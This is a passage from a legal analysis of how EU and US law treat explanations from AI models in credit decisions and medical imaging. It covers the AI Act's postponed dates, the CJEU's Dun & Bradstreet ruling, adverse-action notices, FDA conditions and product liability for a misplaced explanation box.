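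Articles 13, 14 and 26 will not yet be binding in December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as a credit model. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date.

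The date for Article 86, which was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, is less clear because the article is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements but depends on a classification in it. A bank shouldn't assume that the date for the right to an explanation has moved with those for the other duties, and should have a lawyer check the amended text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in colour.

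Article 86 is also limited in scope. It applies to most of the uses on a list in the Act, which includes credit scoring but not medical devices in general. It requires an account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could perhaps give without describing how the model computed its score. It is unsettled how faithful the account must be to the model.

Article 14 may be the hardest of the four for prototype displays to satisfy. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, so a regulator could reasonably ask how such a display helps a person override the model.

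### Explaining what a scoring company "actually applied"

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading ruling on its content is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a scoring company's automated assessment rated her finances as insufficient. Yet the information the scoring company gave her indicated very good credit. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the real assessment.

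The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real result differed from the one the company reported, the company had to explain the real one. It could not refuse to explain because the calculation was complex. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

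"Actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A short summary that misstates the calculation would fail it. Printing all 2,000 of a model's prototype scores would satisfy it but fail the separate requirement to be concise. The CJEU did not say how much a company may simplify. Its suggestion that companies show how different data would have changed the result is easier to follow with simple models, because software can work out exactly which change to the inputs of a short scorecard would have reversed the decision.

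The Vienna court's expert had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. With that list, the customer could have checked whether the explanation was true. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company with such an objection must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. It also ruled that Austria could not have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. The person affected may therefore have to rely on the authority or court to compare the explanation with the model.

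This right applies only to fully automated decisions, but the CJEU interprets that term broadly. Its earlier SCHUFA ruling (2023) treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The scoring company then can't avoid the duty by saying that the operator made the final decision. SCHUFA concerned contracts, and it is unsettled whether the same reasoning would cover a doctor who almost always accepts a model's recommendation.

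### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the official interpretation quoted by Shanklin and colleagues. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

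The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew them in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 it also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither step changed the notice requirements or their official interpretation. The withdrawal therefore doesn't permit lenders to give vague reasons.

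The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine one that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The method first groups related data, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant can understand. It then compares the applicant with a reference, the profile of an approved applicant, and divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors using a version of Shapley values (each factor's average effect). The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

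#### Which approved applicant to compare with

The law gives some support for a reference close to the approval cut-off but does not strictly require one. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, partly to show applicants where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, though another uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the cut-off, but the researchers' own illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

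This choice matters even for a fully readable model. A hypothetical scorecard subtracts 0.5 risk points for every $10,000 of income and adds 0.4 for every 10 percentage points of a credit-card limit in use. An applicant earns $30,000 and uses 60% of the limit.

| Reference | Income | Card use | Extra risk from income | Extra risk from card use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | $35,000 | 30% | 0.25 | 1.20 | Card use |
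| Strong applicant | $90,000 | 25% | 3.00 | 1.40 | Income |

Both breakdowns are exact, but they lead to different notices. Cutting card use to 20% would lower the applicant's risk by 1.6 points, more than the 1.45 points separating the applicant from the first reference. But an applicant who receives the second notice may conclude that only a large pay rise would help.

#### How to divide a joint effect

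Shanklin and colleagues' second question is about factors that matter only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whether or not the other factors are present.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
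|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check that record, even though correcting the error would help more than fixing either listed problem.

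Ranking factors by the right-hand column instead would cause a different problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor gets a zero and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't decide between these methods, so the bank has to justify its choice. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but it can hide the errors that the notice is supposed to help people find.

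A lender could avoid the second problem by using an additive model without interaction terms. It would still have to choose a reference.

### The FDA's question: can the clinician review the basis?

American medical law more directly addresses whether a professional can check a recommendation. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

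Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images, so a prototype model for X-rays or a concept model for photographs of skin is a medical device however good its explanations are.

The review condition matters for models that use ordinary patient records, such as an additive model of pneumonia risk. The FDA's guidance on such software, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language, so a graph for each feature would meet only part of the recommendation. A clinician who sees that the pneumonia model subtracts points for asthma can review the calculation, but also needs to know that the asthma patients in the model's data had received intensive care. The FDA has also taken the view that clinicians can't review a recommendation independently when an emergency leaves them no time.

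The statute sets no minimum score for faithfulness. Whether an explanation that clinicians can read but regularly misunderstand meets the condition is unsettled.

### Injuries and the new Product Liability Directive

For people injured in the EU, the important change in December 2026 is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

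The Directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a state misses that deadline, an injured patient there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

European Union law now clearly counts software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. Financial loss and discrimination don't count on their own, so someone whose bank wrongly refused a loan has to rely on other laws.

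Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, its instructions and its foreseeable uses. A caption such as "the model found a tumour here" could therefore count against a developer if the boxes it describes are often wrong. A warning in the manual wouldn't necessarily help because, according to the Directive's introduction, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

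The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about complex technology. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove.

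Built-in explanations could help either side here. The claimant might use a saved scoring sheet to show what went wrong. The developer might argue that a readable model creates no excessive difficulty, although that argument seems weak if the model relies on an encoder that nobody can read. It is not yet settled how courts will handle these arguments.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A hospital that develops its own system is a manufacturer under the European Union's Directive, even if no one else uses it. The Directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software that researchers supply outside any commercial activity, so if a hospital builds a tool from such software, a patient would have a claim against the hospital but not against the researchers.

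A hospital that buys a system can also become its manufacturer by substantially modifying it without the original manufacturer's authorisation or consent and then putting it into service. Product-safety law may define "substantial" for a given type of product. Where it doesn't, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
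- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The table applies those two conditions to some invented changes by a clinic. The answers are inferences from the text, not rulings.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The clinic moves the cut-off for "suspicious" within a range that the developer assessed | Probably not, because the developer foresaw it |
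| The clinic retrains the model on its own X-rays | Probably, if this changes performance unexpectedly and increases the risk |
| The clinic replaces the developer's boxes with its own heatmaps | Unclear. The predictions stay the same, but a misplaced heatmap may create a new hazard |
| The clinic uses an unchanged screening model to decide whom to send home | Unclear. The use has changed, but arguably not the product |

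Even if the modification is substantial, the clinic can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. A clinic that had changed only the cut-off could make this argument about a misplaced box.

### Does choosing an interpretable model discharge any duty?

Using a particular type of model is not enough to satisfy any of these rules. The rules concern the reasons on a notice, the information a person receives, the user's ability to interpret an output, or the safety of a product. A short scorecard comes closest to satisfying one of them by design, because the lender can be certain which factors it scored. But the lender still has to choose a reference and write an accurate notice. With a deep prototype or concept model, the developer also has to test whether the labels and pictures mean what they appear to mean.

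An interpretable model can increase a developer's exposure to liability. A black-box model that displays only "suspicious" does not show where the problem is. If the developer adds a box marking the location, patients and doctors are entitled to expect that location to be correct.

Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer's black box isn't defective merely because an interpretable alternative exists. A patient might still argue under national negligence law that a careful hospital would have chosen the alternative. That argument would depend on evidence that the alternative's explanations prevent mistakes, and user studies provide only limited support for this.

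### A hypothetical case: a box on the wrong lung

In January 2027, a developer launches a prototype model for chest X-rays in an EU country that has implemented the Directive. In March, the model rates a patient's X-ray at a clinic "suspicious". The screen shows a box on the left lung next to a stored patch of a tumour. The radiologist recognises an old scar in the box and reports nothing new. Most of the score came from a small tumour in the right lung, which doctors find eight months later, when it is harder to treat.

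The model's prediction was right, so a clinic that tested only predictions would have counted this case as a success. The harm came from the explanation and how the radiologist used it.

| Party | What it should have known | Where the law is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Enlarged similarity maps can highlight the wrong place, as researchers had shown by 2023 | Whether a misplaced box makes a system defective if its predictions are accurate |
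| Clinic | Whether the boxes were right on its own X-rays, which a test on local images could have revealed | How much testing a careful clinic must do before the AI Act's duties apply |
| Radiologist | A "suspicious" rating is a reason to examine the whole X-ray, not just the box | How far a professional may rely on an explanation that her employer told her to use |

The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. European Union law allows this defence, though member states may restrict it. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the developer knew, so a developer would have difficulty using the defence just because it had never read work such as Wolf and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

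The developer could also argue that the box is only information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. That seems weak, because the software computes the box as one of its functions. A better argument is that any competent radiologist would have read both lungs, so her failure to do so, rather than the box, caused the delay. The patient would have to show that a correctly placed box would probably have led to an earlier diagnosis, unless the court presumes causation.

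If the court finds that the defect and the radiologist's mistake both contributed, the developer can't use her mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. It may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law.

The claim against the clinic would normally depend on national negligence law, since the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common EU rules on fault and AI in 2025. Article 26 of the AI Act won't bind the clinic in March 2027, because it doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028. A court might still treat the article as a guide to what a careful clinic does. The clinic's position would be much worse if two of its radiologists had already complained that the boxes missed their targets, because it would have known about the fault and left the display unchanged.

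Nobody can expect the radiologist to know how an encoder combines pixels from the whole image. But if professional standards require her to read the whole X-ray, the box doesn't excuse her from doing so. She would be less responsible if the clinic had told her in training that the box marks the area the score is based on.

The analysis would change if the developer had launched the system in 2025, because the old directive would apply, and it is uncertain whether software counts as a product under that directive. A major update in 2027 could still bring the system under the new rules, because the European Union treats a substantially modified product as a new one from the moment of the change. The analysis would also change if the clinic had replaced the developer's boxes with its own, because the patient might then have a claim against the clinic as a manufacturer, without having to prove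 negligence.

### Contract terms and records to obtain

Many of these uncertainties are easier to handle before a purchase than in court. A contract can also bring forward the AI Act's duties, for example by requiring instructions that already meet Article 13. A deployer should ask for these terms:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| A written statement of which claims the explanation supports: use, meaning, place or completeness | The developer can't later say that the box was only an illustration |
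| All test results for the explanation, including failures, with the model version and the population tested | The deployer can see what it still has to check locally |
| Access to the scores, and the right to run its own tests | Most checks need the scores, and some suppliers might otherwise refuse |
| Notice before any change to the model or the display, with time to retest | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
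| A list of changes that the deployer may make, which the developer has included in its risk assessment | The deployer is less likely to become a manufacturer by accident |
| Help with requests for explanations and with court orders, including confidential disclosure to an authority | The deployer may owe an explanation that only the developer can supply |
| An agreement on who bears the cost of a claim | Several parties may owe the patient the full amount |

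A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient under the Directive. A deployer that builds its own product should also read the contract clauses on recovering costs, because a small software company may ask it to waive the right to reclaim compensation for a defective component. The European Union allows such waivers.

Records matter as much as terms because a patient generally has three years to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The outer limit is ten years from the product's launch, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is therefore far too short for a hospital, though data-protection law limits how long it may keep patient data.

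For each case, the hospital should save the input, the scores, the versions of the model and the display, the screen as the professional saw it, and the professional's decision. Many systems might save only the prediction. In the clinic's case, the record would then contain only the word "suspicious", and nobody could later show that the box had been on the wrong lung.
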